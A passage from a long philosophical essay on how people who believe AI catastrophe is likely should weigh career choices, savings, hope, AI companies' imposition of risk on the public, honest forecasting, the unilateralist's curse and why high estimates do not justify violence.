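Thornley still thinks that an ordinary reader's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to take seriously, because she is at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, since meeting a president is much easier than changing his mind. More concretely, in one commenter's experience, politicians and their staff are fairly easy to meet, many already distrust the technology companies, and one conversation with them achieves more than almost anything else.

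Other readers defended the reply that Thornley criticises, saying that people usually give it when the question is what a government or the whole world should do. A government can probably lower a high risk if it tries, so it is reasonable to answer that the risk is high. Thornley accepted this, but he had mostly heard the reply given to individuals worried about their own careers.

A tiny chance can also be worth taking when it is one of many. A commenter changed the story so that you can perform a huge number of acts, each requiring a sacrifice and having a tiny chance of helping. Together, they are certain to do good that far outweighs the sacrifices. If you refused each one as a mugging, everyone would go to hell. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives a real example. Engine failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights, and a pilot who skips a briefing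 or some training will very probably land safely anyway. Yet people admire pilots who prepare for emergencies they will probably never see, and nobody considers them victims of a mugging.

Attempts to help can also do harm. A reader pointed out that many people in AI safety think some of their colleagues' projects raise the risk, and Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should consider both her chance of averting a catastrophe and her chance of causing one. If she has a 1 in a million chance of averting one and a 0.4 in a million chance of causing one, she lowers the risk by only 0.6 in a million.

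### Why the average is not the effect of one more person

Suppose 10,000 people working on AI safety together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Their average share is

$$\frac{0.01}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected lives each. It is tempting to tell a student that if she joins them, she will save 8,000 lives in expectation. But the average describes the people already working, and her effect is the difference between what 10,001 people would achieve and what 10,000 would:

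| What happens if she joins | Fall in the risk | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| The total effect grows with the square root of the number of people | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| She has the average effect, but takes a job that somebody 90% as good would have done | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| The field has more people than it has computers or managers for | about 0 | about 0 |
| The whole effect depends on a project that is one person short | 1 in 100 | 80 million |

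The second row leaves out whatever the other applicant does instead, which could bring the figure back up.

Derek Parfit warned against confusing a person's share of what a group achieves with the effect of that person's own act, in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on "mistakes in moral mathematics". Chappell (2021), in *Parfit’s Ethics*, discusses this mistake and three others: considering only the effects of single acts and not the combined effects of a set of acts, ignoring small chances, and ignoring small or imperceptible effects. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives an example of the share mistake. Five people together save 25 lives, although four people would have been enough. If each takes credit for five lives, each seems to have done more good than they would have by leaving to save one other person who would otherwise die. But if one of them had left to do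 that, 26 people would have lived.

### Acts that seem to make no difference

Someone could conclude from this that she may as well stay at home. Shelly Kagan, a moral philosopher, argues against that conclusion with the example of buying a chicken. No butcher notices one sale. But he has to notice sales in bulk, so suppose he orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order, and the order is for 25 chickens. Her expected effect is

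$$\tfrac{1}{25} \times 25 = 1 \text{ chicken}$$

which is exactly what it would be if the butcher ordered one new bird per sale. The number 25 cancels out, so she doesn't need to know it.

Strictly, whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If 67 people buy chickens, none of them makes a difference, including the one who bought the fiftieth, because without her the next customer would have bought the fiftieth. If exactly 50 people buy, every one of them makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any of them had stayed away. Kagan allows one exception, for a customer who knows for certain that 66 other people will buy chickens that day. She knows her purchase changes nothing, so her effect on the chickens gives her no reason to refrain.

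Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this exception is closer to the normal case. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. A threshold therefore exists, but a customer who knows these facts should be almost certain that her purchase won't be the one that crosses it. Her expected effect is close to zero shirts, not one. Budolfson thinks that meat, electricity and many other goods have similar buffers, which nearly always absorb one person's choice. A vote also has almost no chance of being decisive if one candidate has a reliable lead.

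Budolfson is right that "one of *n* people" doesn't imply "a 1 in *n* chance of making the difference". The chance depends on how close the total is likely to come to the threshold. Say a government will regulate AI if a petition reaches 100,000 signatures. Someone who thinks it will get about 300,000 without her has practically no chance of making the difference. But if she thinks the number of other signatures is equally likely to be anything from 90,000 to 109,999, her chance is 1 in 20,000, five times the 1 in 100,000 implied by an equal share.

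His argument therefore has less force against work on existential risk than against giving up chicken. It relies on knowing that a buffer exists, as Richard's customer knows from years of sales. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophe, and nobody knows whether present efforts fall just short of what is needed or are a thousand times too small. A person should therefore spread her probability over these possibilities. She will probably have a small chance of making the difference, though it may be far from her equal share.

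### Effects too small to notice

Kagan's argument depends on a threshold, and some harms don't seem to have one. In a case he adapts from Parfit, a thousand people each flip one switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current so little that the victim can't feel the change, but all thousand together cause agony. If no single switch makes the pain worse, it is hard to say what any one person did wrong.

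Parfit argued that a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with him that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of others, but finds all three of his arguments for that view, including this one, highly questionable. Kagan finds it difficult to believe that a pain can get worse without feeling worse, and denies that there could be a case in which no single switch makes a difference the victim can feel. With no switches on, the victim would say he is not in pain. If no additional switch ever made a difference he could feel, he would have to say the same with all thousand on, when he is screaming. Kagan concludes that at least one switch must change how he feels, so there is a threshold.

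The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks he dismisses such cases too quickly. His argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to create one, yet a million grains make a heap. The victim has to start saying "yes" at some point, but that may be because "in pain" is a vague phrase rather than because he suddenly feels worse.

Unlike extinction, where either some people are left or nobody is, other existential catastrophes might be vague in this way. If humanity loses control of its future because thousands of companies and ministries each hand over one more decision to AI systems, there may be no single handover that causes the loss.

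Nefsky proposes that an act can help without making a difference. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she describes a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton and sees her vote as progress towards a Clinton victory, though she doesn't imagine it will decide the election. Nefsky thinks the voter is right about something important. On her account, an act helps if the good outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act in that way. Another vote is therefore not superfluous while Clinton might still lose partly because too few people vote for her. Nefsky develops the idea further in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*.

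In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in certain cases, so it may not show that anyone has a reason to help. He also argues that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it isn't the one Nefsky identifies. A more practical problem is that someone choosing between a job in AI safety and a job preventing malaria needs to know how much she would help in each, not just that she would help.

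### If similar people choose alike

Perhaps the student is wrong to consider only her own choice. A thousand other people with the same training have read the same arguments and are making the same decision. If she decides to join the field, that is some evidence that more of them will.

Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news, so she should count what her choice indicates about other people. Suppose she expects 510 of the thousand others to join if she does, and 500 if she doesn't. If each person lowers the risk by one in a million, her joining is associated with a reduction of 11 in a million, one from her and ten from the others. Under causal decision theory, she should count only what her choice causes, which is a reduction of one in a million unless she influences the others.

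A standard objection to the evidential answer uses the example of a gene that causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be evidence that you have the gene, but giving it up wouldn't change your genes. Evidentialists reply that if you were playing a game against an exact copy of yourself, who was certain to reason as you do, it would seem foolish to ignore that your copy will do whatever you do.

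Real people are not copies of one another, and the correlation between the student's choice and other people's may be close to zero. By the time she makes her final choice, she already knows her own values and which arguments moved her. The choice itself adds little to what she can infer from these about people like her. The correlation may even be negative, because if the field has a fixed number of jobs, taking one leaves fewer for others.

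Even a strong correlation changes less than it seems to, because the sacrifices are correlated too. An evidentialist who counts ten other people's contributions should also count the ten careers they gave up. If she cares equally about everyone and each contribution does the same amount of good, the benefits and sacrifices both grow elevenfold, so the comparison between them doesn't change. Correlation matters more if the work succeeds only when enough people contribute, or if she cares less about other people's careers than about her own. Under both theories, she should count her real influence on others, such as persuading a friend to join.

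### How much can a high estimate ask?

A person who lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million gains only about 26 minutes of life in expectation, if she has fifty years left to live. The case for changing her career has to rest on the other eight billion people, and it looks overwhelming because she would save 8,000 of them in expectation. If morality required everyone to do whatever saves the most lives, that would outweigh nearly anything she might want for herself.

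Many philosophers think morality can't reasonably require so much, because people would have no room left to live their own lives. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part. Suppose a precaution costs £80 billion. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is £10 each, though a fair division would have the rich pay more. On Murphy's view, someone who has paid her share doesn't have to make up for those who paid nothing.

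The usual objection to the view that you owe only your fair share is a case in which two children are drowning in a pond and two adults are standing beside it. If the other adult walks away, most people think you should rescue both children, although your fair share was one. The objection is strong when the second rescue only gets your coat wet, but weaker when doing what others fail to do would take your whole working life, which is closer to the student's position.

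A person who raises her p(doom) from 10% to 50% doesn't by itself acquire a greater moral obligation, because she can't necessarily reduce a larger risk by more. A large obligation also doesn't imply working every hour. Someone who works 80 hours a week for two years and then collapses has done a fifth as much work as someone who works 40 hours a week for twenty years.

### Wanting to be the one who helps

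*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) asks whether people who want to do good should care about making a difference themselves. In one example, Jacinta sees a child drowning in a pond with space for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do a better job, but she jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child. In another, Jon is helping after a landslide and hopes that it was a severe one, because he would then save six people, although 14 would die. In a mild one, he would save two and one would die. Neither Jacinta nor Jon simply wants things to go as well as possible.

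The mistake is harder to spot when nobody knows what will work. Evie has $1,000 to give away and believes that reducing the risk of extinction does the most good in expectation. But her donation has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction, so she gives to malaria nets instead, which feels less risky. Greaves and colleagues point out that it is less risky only in the sense that Evie is more likely to have achieved something, and her caution doesn't make the world any safer.

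If everyone thinks like this, their choices can together guarantee a worse result. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed if both men choose them. Each man dislikes the thought of saving nobody, so each chooses the safe project. Together they save four lives and do some harm, when two risky projects would have saved four lives without doing any harm.

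AI safety research may be in a similar position. If ten research groups pursue ten different ideas and only one can work, nine will have spent years on ideas that fail. Each group might therefore prefer a modest project that is sure to achieve something, but if they all chose one, nobody would find the idea that works.

Greaves and colleagues suggest that people like Jacinta and Evie may be driven by a wish for a meaningful life, which is different from benevolence. They don't claim that it is wrong to want your own life to count for something. Evie may also have other good reasons for buying the nets, such as doubting that anyone can tell a chance of one in a trillion trillion from a much smaller one.

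### Trying when you expect to fail

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post saying that humanity was not going to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI, and that people should aim to help it "die with dignity". In spite of the date and the joke about a new strategy for his organisation, he was serious about how bad the prospects looked. He thought people found it hard to keep working for survival when nothing they could do would make it likely, so he offered them a goal that they could make progress on. He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. If *s* is the probability of survival, the measure in bits is

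$$\log_2 \frac{s}{1-s}$$

and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the odds from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 500 scores as much as raising them from even to 2 to 1.

Measuring progress in log-odds doesn't change how plans rank, provided a person applies it to her overall probability of survival, because whatever raises that probability also raises its log-odds. But it can mislead as a count of achievements. Gaining one bit, which doubles the odds, adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival when the odds are 1 to 1,000, and about 17 when they are even. Yudkowsky allowed for this difference, writing that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought survival was about 50% likely, and that he could now be a little kinder to himself.

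He also warned against assuming whatever a plan needs to work just because we are dead otherwise. People who reason like this rarely stop at one assumption. If a plan needs three independent strokes of luck, each 20% likely, there is only a 0.8% chance that all three happen, and the plan may do damage if they don't. The same argument applies to anyone who might use his pessimism to justify something desperate, and he told readers not to lie or abandon their ethics for schemes that wouldn't save anyone.

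Many readers disliked the "dying with dignity" framing. One said it amounted to giving up emotionally, whatever the right course of action was. Another recommended trying several attitudes and keeping whichever works, since people differ so much. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, finds the framing demotivating and depressing. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win, and a good player who is behind makes the moves that would win if that card came. This approach is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning as long as the player remembers how unlikely the card is and doesn't risk everything on drawing it.

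In 2024 MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, said it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. So the people who had announced near-certain defeat kept trying, but moved their effort to something they thought had a better chance.

### Hope

Philosophers usually use "hope" in a sense that doesn't require changing a probability estimate. On the traditional account, to hope for an outcome is to want it and to believe that it is possible but not certain. Someone who wants humanity to survive can therefore hope for it while putting extinction at 99%, but not at 100%. People who worry about AI sometimes use "hope" differently, to mean persuading yourself that survival is more likely than you thought.

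That account doesn't explain why two patients can want a cure equally badly and agree, correctly, that an experimental drug has a very small chance of working, yet one is full of hope and the other is in despair. The philosopher Adrienne Martin argues in *How We Hope* (2013) that the hopeful patient treats that chance as a good enough reason to imagine recovering, look forward to it and make some plans around it, while the other patient does not.

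If Martin is right, a forecaster with a high p(doom) can be both honest and hopeful, but she has to be careful about what her plans rely on. Picturing a world that got through safely can keep her working. If she promised her children that it will happen, though, she would be claiming something she doesn't believe.

The closest experiments on whether gloomy forecasts make people give up concern climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven short messages and exercises on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Frightening facts made people about 12% more willing to share climate information online. But none of the eleven made people do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less. Bad news may therefore do more to make people talk about a problem than work on it. However, the experiment measured only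 a few minutes of effort and didn't give anyone a probability of extinction, so it is weak evidence about someone who has believed for years that the risk is 50%.

### Saving for old age

A 30-year-old who thinks catastrophe is likely may wonder whether to pay into a pension. She needs to estimate the probability that a catastrophe makes her savings useless before she can spend them. If she puts extinction at 50% by 2100 but will retire in the 2060s, that probability is lower, perhaps 30%.

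Imagine that she divides her lifetime earnings between two equally long periods, working life and old age, and ignore interest. How much she should keep for old age depends on *γ*, the measure in Jones's model of how quickly extra money loses its value. The best share to keep is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{1/\gamma}}{1 + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where *p* is the probability that she never gets to use it:

| Probability that the savings are useless | Share to keep if *γ* = 1 | Share to keep if *γ* = 2 |
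|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% |
| 90% | 9% | 24% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |

A 10% risk of existential catastrophe should hardly change how much someone saves. People in Britain already have about a one in ten chance of dying between 30 and 65 from ordinary causes, and few see that as a reason not to save. Even if the risk were 90%, someone with a *γ* of 2 should keep about a quarter of her money, because she would still have a one in ten chance of needing it for decades.

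The table covers only the risk that she won't live to spend the money. AI could also make everyone so rich that her savings hardly matter, which is a reason to save less, or it could take her job and leave her living on what she owns, which is a reason to save more. She might reasonably keep more of her savings where she can reach them before retirement, even if that costs her some tax relief. Running up debts she could never repay is much harder to justify, because she would still owe them if no catastrophe happened.

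## What do people who believe a high estimate owe to others?

Someone who stops paying into her pension because she expects a catastrophe is mainly risking her own income in old age. Some people with high estimates run companies that build the technology they fear, which puts everyone else at risk as well.

### What the builders say

On 17 September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". He was more interested in the other 75%, in which things go "really, really well", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, put the risk of a catastrophic outcome at 10–20% in March 2025. By 26 September 2026 he put the chance of a good outcome at about 90% and a bad one at 10%, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания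 машин* (2026).

Other executives avoid numbers. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said in 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but that he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) describes an August 2026 interview in which Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind said that giving a probability of extinction was "just guessing", though the risk was "not zero".

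Their main reason for continuing is that others would build the technology anyway. Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't", and that you can be sad about it "or join the club" (quoted in MyJoyOnline, *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*). Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a November sequel, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

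### May anyone impose a 10% risk on everyone?

*The Economist* asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10–20% chance of exploding and killing him. He said yes, 赵 reports in *马斯克最新访谈*. But unlike a rocket passenger, most of the eight billion people whom AI might kill haven't chosen to take the risk.

Imposing a risk on people without their consent can't always be wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out in *Imposing Risks* (1986) that a person who lights a gas stove to make coffee creates a tiny risk of killing her neighbour in an explosion. If she needed permission from everyone she might harm, she could hardly do anything. A 10% risk of death is very different, but we need to explain why.

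The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to have others expose them to risk, but that a fair social system of risk-taking can override this right if it works to their advantage. Driving is roughly such a system. Each driver endangers the others, but almost everyone gains from living in a society with cars. Hansson later added that people who bear a risk should have as much influence over it as they can all have without losing the benefits. AI development does badly on this condition, because a few companies decide how much risk to take and nearly everyone else has no say. The companies also couldn't compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe, as a careless driver's insurer can after a crash.

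In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek explains why a risk can wrong people even if it never harms them. Suppose someone hides traps in a field, and you happen to walk across without stepping on one. You are unhurt, but the traps took away your option of crossing safely. An AI that might kill everyone takes away the safe options of every person alive, since nobody can move out of its way. This account explains what is bad about imposing a risk, but not how large a risk is too large.

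Benefits to the people at risk can sometimes justify a risk they didn't agree to. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent disability. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick thinks we may choose the second, although about a thousand children will probably die, because the gamble is in each child's interest.

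A 10% risk from AI might pass this test if the benefits were large enough. A woman with 60 years left to live loses six of them in expectation, so a successful AI would have to lengthen her life by at least 6.7 years to make up for the risk. A man with ten years left would need only 1.1 more. But she may do better if the company builds AI later and more safely, as in Bostrom's models of waiting. She then has a complaint against the faster plan, while a dying patient whom the AI could cure has a complaint against the slower one.

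Frick's test doesn't settle whose complaint is stronger, and the company is badly placed to decide because it profits from speed. Unanimous consent is impossible, since one refusal among eight billion people would block everything. A more realistic requirement already applies to aircraft and nuclear reactors. A public authority sets the acceptable risk, and the operator has to show that it meets that standard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) observes that societies routinely impose strict safeguards against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would kill far fewer people.

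So a company that believes the risk is 10% and proceeds on its own authority seems to wrong the people it endangers. Its best defence is that those people would face the danger even if it stopped.

### "Others would do it anyway"

This defence depends on what the risk would be without the company. Suppose the risk is 10% with five companies in the race. If the most careful one left, and its staff and customers went to less careful rivals, the risk might rise to 12%. If its departure slowed the race, the risk might fall to 8%. Someone who knows only that the company's head puts the risk at 10% can't tell whether the company is raising or lowering the risk.

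Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic makes other companies better. He says many people take jobs there because of its safety practices, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in those practices. He also admits that leading the field speeds it up. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, so Amodei, as its head, has strong reasons to believe that it should keep going.

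Even if the defence is true, it may not be a full excuse. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, a chemist who hates chemical weapons but needs work. A laboratory that makes them offers him a job, and if he refuses, it will go to someone who would do the work more eagerly. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Others think he should take the job and work slowly. But hardly anyone thinks he should take it and work as fast as he can. A company would be doing something similar if it joined a race in order to make the race safer and then did whatever it took to win.

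If several companies use this defence, and each will build as long as the others do, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. But if all the companies and governments stopped together, nobody would be left to "do it anyway". At best, the defence excuses a company for not stopping alone. It gives the company no reason to oppose a rule that would also bind its rivals, and a strong reason to ask for one.

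In September 2026, Amodei asked for coordinated limits on the pace of AI development, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. These reactions make the claim that others would continue more plausible, but governments change their minds, and by November Amodei was praising American steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents.

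One can test whether a builder relies on the defence that he can't stop AI by asking what he would do if he could stop everyone. Musk has said that even if there were a stop button, perhaps people shouldn't press it, because the most likely result of AI is abundance for all (IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026)). If he means this, his justification depends little on being unable to stop AI. He thinks the gamble is worth taking, so he owes the people he endangers an argument about benefits and consent.

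Amodei also gives two reasons when he uses the phrase "both infeasible and undesirable", and only the first would disappear if a worldwide agreement became possible. He rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and says people can make the risks very small with the right choices. If he is right, a remaining risk of 25% would be harder to justify, because most of it would be avoidable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise is weaker than it may sound, since someone can think a safe outcome is possible and still expect a disaster. A clearer commitment would specify a level of risk and who judges whether the company has reached it.

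Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. People could reasonably expect an argument from someone who is taking the risk on their behalf.

### Is an honest pessimist more to blame?

Two people could build the same system with the same precautions, one believing it has a 20% chance of killing everyone and the other sincerely believing the chance is one in 10,000. The first would seem more culpable. Criminal law often similarly distinguishes recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) from negligence (failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed).

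But sincerity isn't always an excuse. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about its safety, but he talks himself out of them, watches the ship leave with a light heart, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

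An AI executive who gives a low estimate after studying the evidence and listening to critics is in a better position than the shipowner, but one who gives it because a high estimate would be bad for business is in the same position, even if he has come to believe it. Refusing to give an estimate doesn't help either, because the risk to other people is the same whether or not the executive has estimated it.

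Executives should not keep high estimates to themselves. The pessimist is more culpable because he believes the estimate and builds anyway. By stating it, he gives the public and the government a chance to stop him. If people blamed executives only for saying "20%", executives could avoid blame by saying nothing, and everyone else would know less about the danger.

### What forecasters owe their readers

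A person who publishes an estimate owes readers the details that make it clear, such as the event and the period, and some idea of how uncertain the estimate is. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, discussing a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10% was not unreasonable. A headline that reported only the second remark would make him sound much surer than he was.

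Estimates change as people repeat them. In Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei was asked for the probability "specifically that it destroys humanity", but his answer was about things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* states that Musk repeated his estimate of 10–20% in the July interview, while 赵 says only that he didn't deny it when the interviewer brought it up. After Evan Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10%, Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explained that this was his personal view and not Anthropic's. Hubinger later said that the risk from today's models was low. Forecasters can't prevent every misreading, but they can put the most important qualification in the same sentence as the number and correct errors they see.

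An estimate that is too high can do harm. In 1976 American officials feared a deadly flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused a paralysing illness in roughly one recipient in 100,000. Exaggerated forecasts of an AI catastrophe could delay useful medicines, frighten people into bad decisions about their own lives, and make them less likely to believe the next warning.

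Reassurance can be just as harmful. Shortly before an earthquake killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a civil protection official told the public that a series of small tremors posed no danger. Relatives of some victims said their families had stayed indoors because of such assurances. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court later cleared the scientists and shortened the official's sentence.

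A forecaster should publish the figure she would give a friend in private. She shouldn't round it up on the grounds that a missed catastrophe would be far worse than a false alarm, because the same caution could then be applied twice, as with Jonas's rule. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, says that AI executives try to sound sensible in the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". Others suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Both concerns are a reason for forecasters who work for these companies, or own shares in them, to say so when they give a number.

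### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose a group of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think they should keep it secret. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, use this example to describe a general problem. When several people can each take an action alone, and all of them want what is best for everyone, the action will happen more often than it should. It takes only one person who overestimates its benefits. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *e* of wrongly judging the action justified, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

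$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

For ten people who each have a 5% chance of error, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%:

| People who could act | Each has a 1% chance of error | Each has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions. The winner is the bidder who valued the item most highly, so she has probably paid too much. Likewise, a person who finds that she alone thinks a drastic act is justified should suspect that she has made the largest mistake.

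Learning that others have rejected an act can greatly reduce a person's confidence that it is justified. Suppose an act is as likely to be justified as not, and each person who considers it has a 95% chance of judging correctly. If one person judges it justified and knows nothing else, her odds of being right are 19 to 1. If she learns that another person has independently rejected it, her odds fall to even. After a second such rejection, they fall to 1 to 19. She may have information that the others lack, but then she should show it to them before acting.

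The unilateralist's curse also applies to the companies building superintelligence. If ten companies each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that their system is safe to launch, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will launch an unsafe system, even if all ten have good intentions. The other nine can't prevent this just by agreeing that launching is unsafe. This is a good argument for taking the decision away from individual companies.

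Too little action is also possible when any one person can block something good. If ten countries must all approve a treaty that would benefit everyone, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 40% of the time. So an agreement on AI shouldn't give every country a veto.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes, as a remedy for the curse, a principle that discourages people from acting alone. Effective Altruism Concepts' *unilateralists curse* lists some ways to follow it, such as discussing the act with the others first, voting on it, or deferring to the group.

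*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that society has often needed people who acted without its approval, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to a general rule of conformity, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers only drastic acts nobody can undo. When Coxon resigned and published his warning, he acted alone, but his critics could answer him and people could decide for themselves whether to believe him. People have no such choice when someone releases a virus or blows up a building.

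### Why a high estimate doesn't justify violence

Believing that extinction is 90% likely does not by itself free a person from ordinary moral rules. Her estimate concerns only how serious the threat is, and the usual justification for using force in defence of others requires much more than a serious threat. The force must also be necessary, likely to work and proportionate, and it must be aimed at someone who is responsible for the threat.

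Violence against AI companies would almost certainly fail the other conditions. If rivals would build the technology anyway, destroying one laboratory or killing one executive would barely delay it. If they wouldn't, laws and public pressure have a good chance of working, so violence isn't necessary. In either case, violence would discredit everyone else who warns of the danger and might make companies more secretive. Its victims would include engineers who have considered the same arguments and honestly disagree with them.

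Another reason to reject violence doesn't depend on its consequences. If one person's private estimate were enough to justify violence, everyone else's would be too. Someone convinced that AI would soon cure most diseases could point to the roughly 60 million people who die each year and claim the same right to attack those who delay it. People with opposite forecasts can live together only if none of them treats a forecast as permission to use force.

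The best-known pessimists have mostly called for governments to act. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky told readers not to abandon their ethics for desperate schemes. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy data centres by air strike if a country broke limits on computing power. He was proposing that states enforce an international limit, not that private citizens carry out such attacks, though many readers still found this shocking. Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute he co-founded, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would rely on inspections and sanctions, and would disrupt forbidden projects if necessary. Coxon wants the companies to coordinate, and perhaps to pause increases in their systems' abilities.

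Governments can justify coercion that private people can't, because they can make rules in public, apply them to everyone and change them if the forecast turns out to be wrong. But an air strike on another country's data centre could start a war, possibly a nuclear one, and a government should consider that risk along with the risk of an AI catastrophe. A government acting alone is also subject to the unilateralist's curse. If ten nuclear powers each had a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to attack, the chance of at least one unjustified attack would again be 40%.
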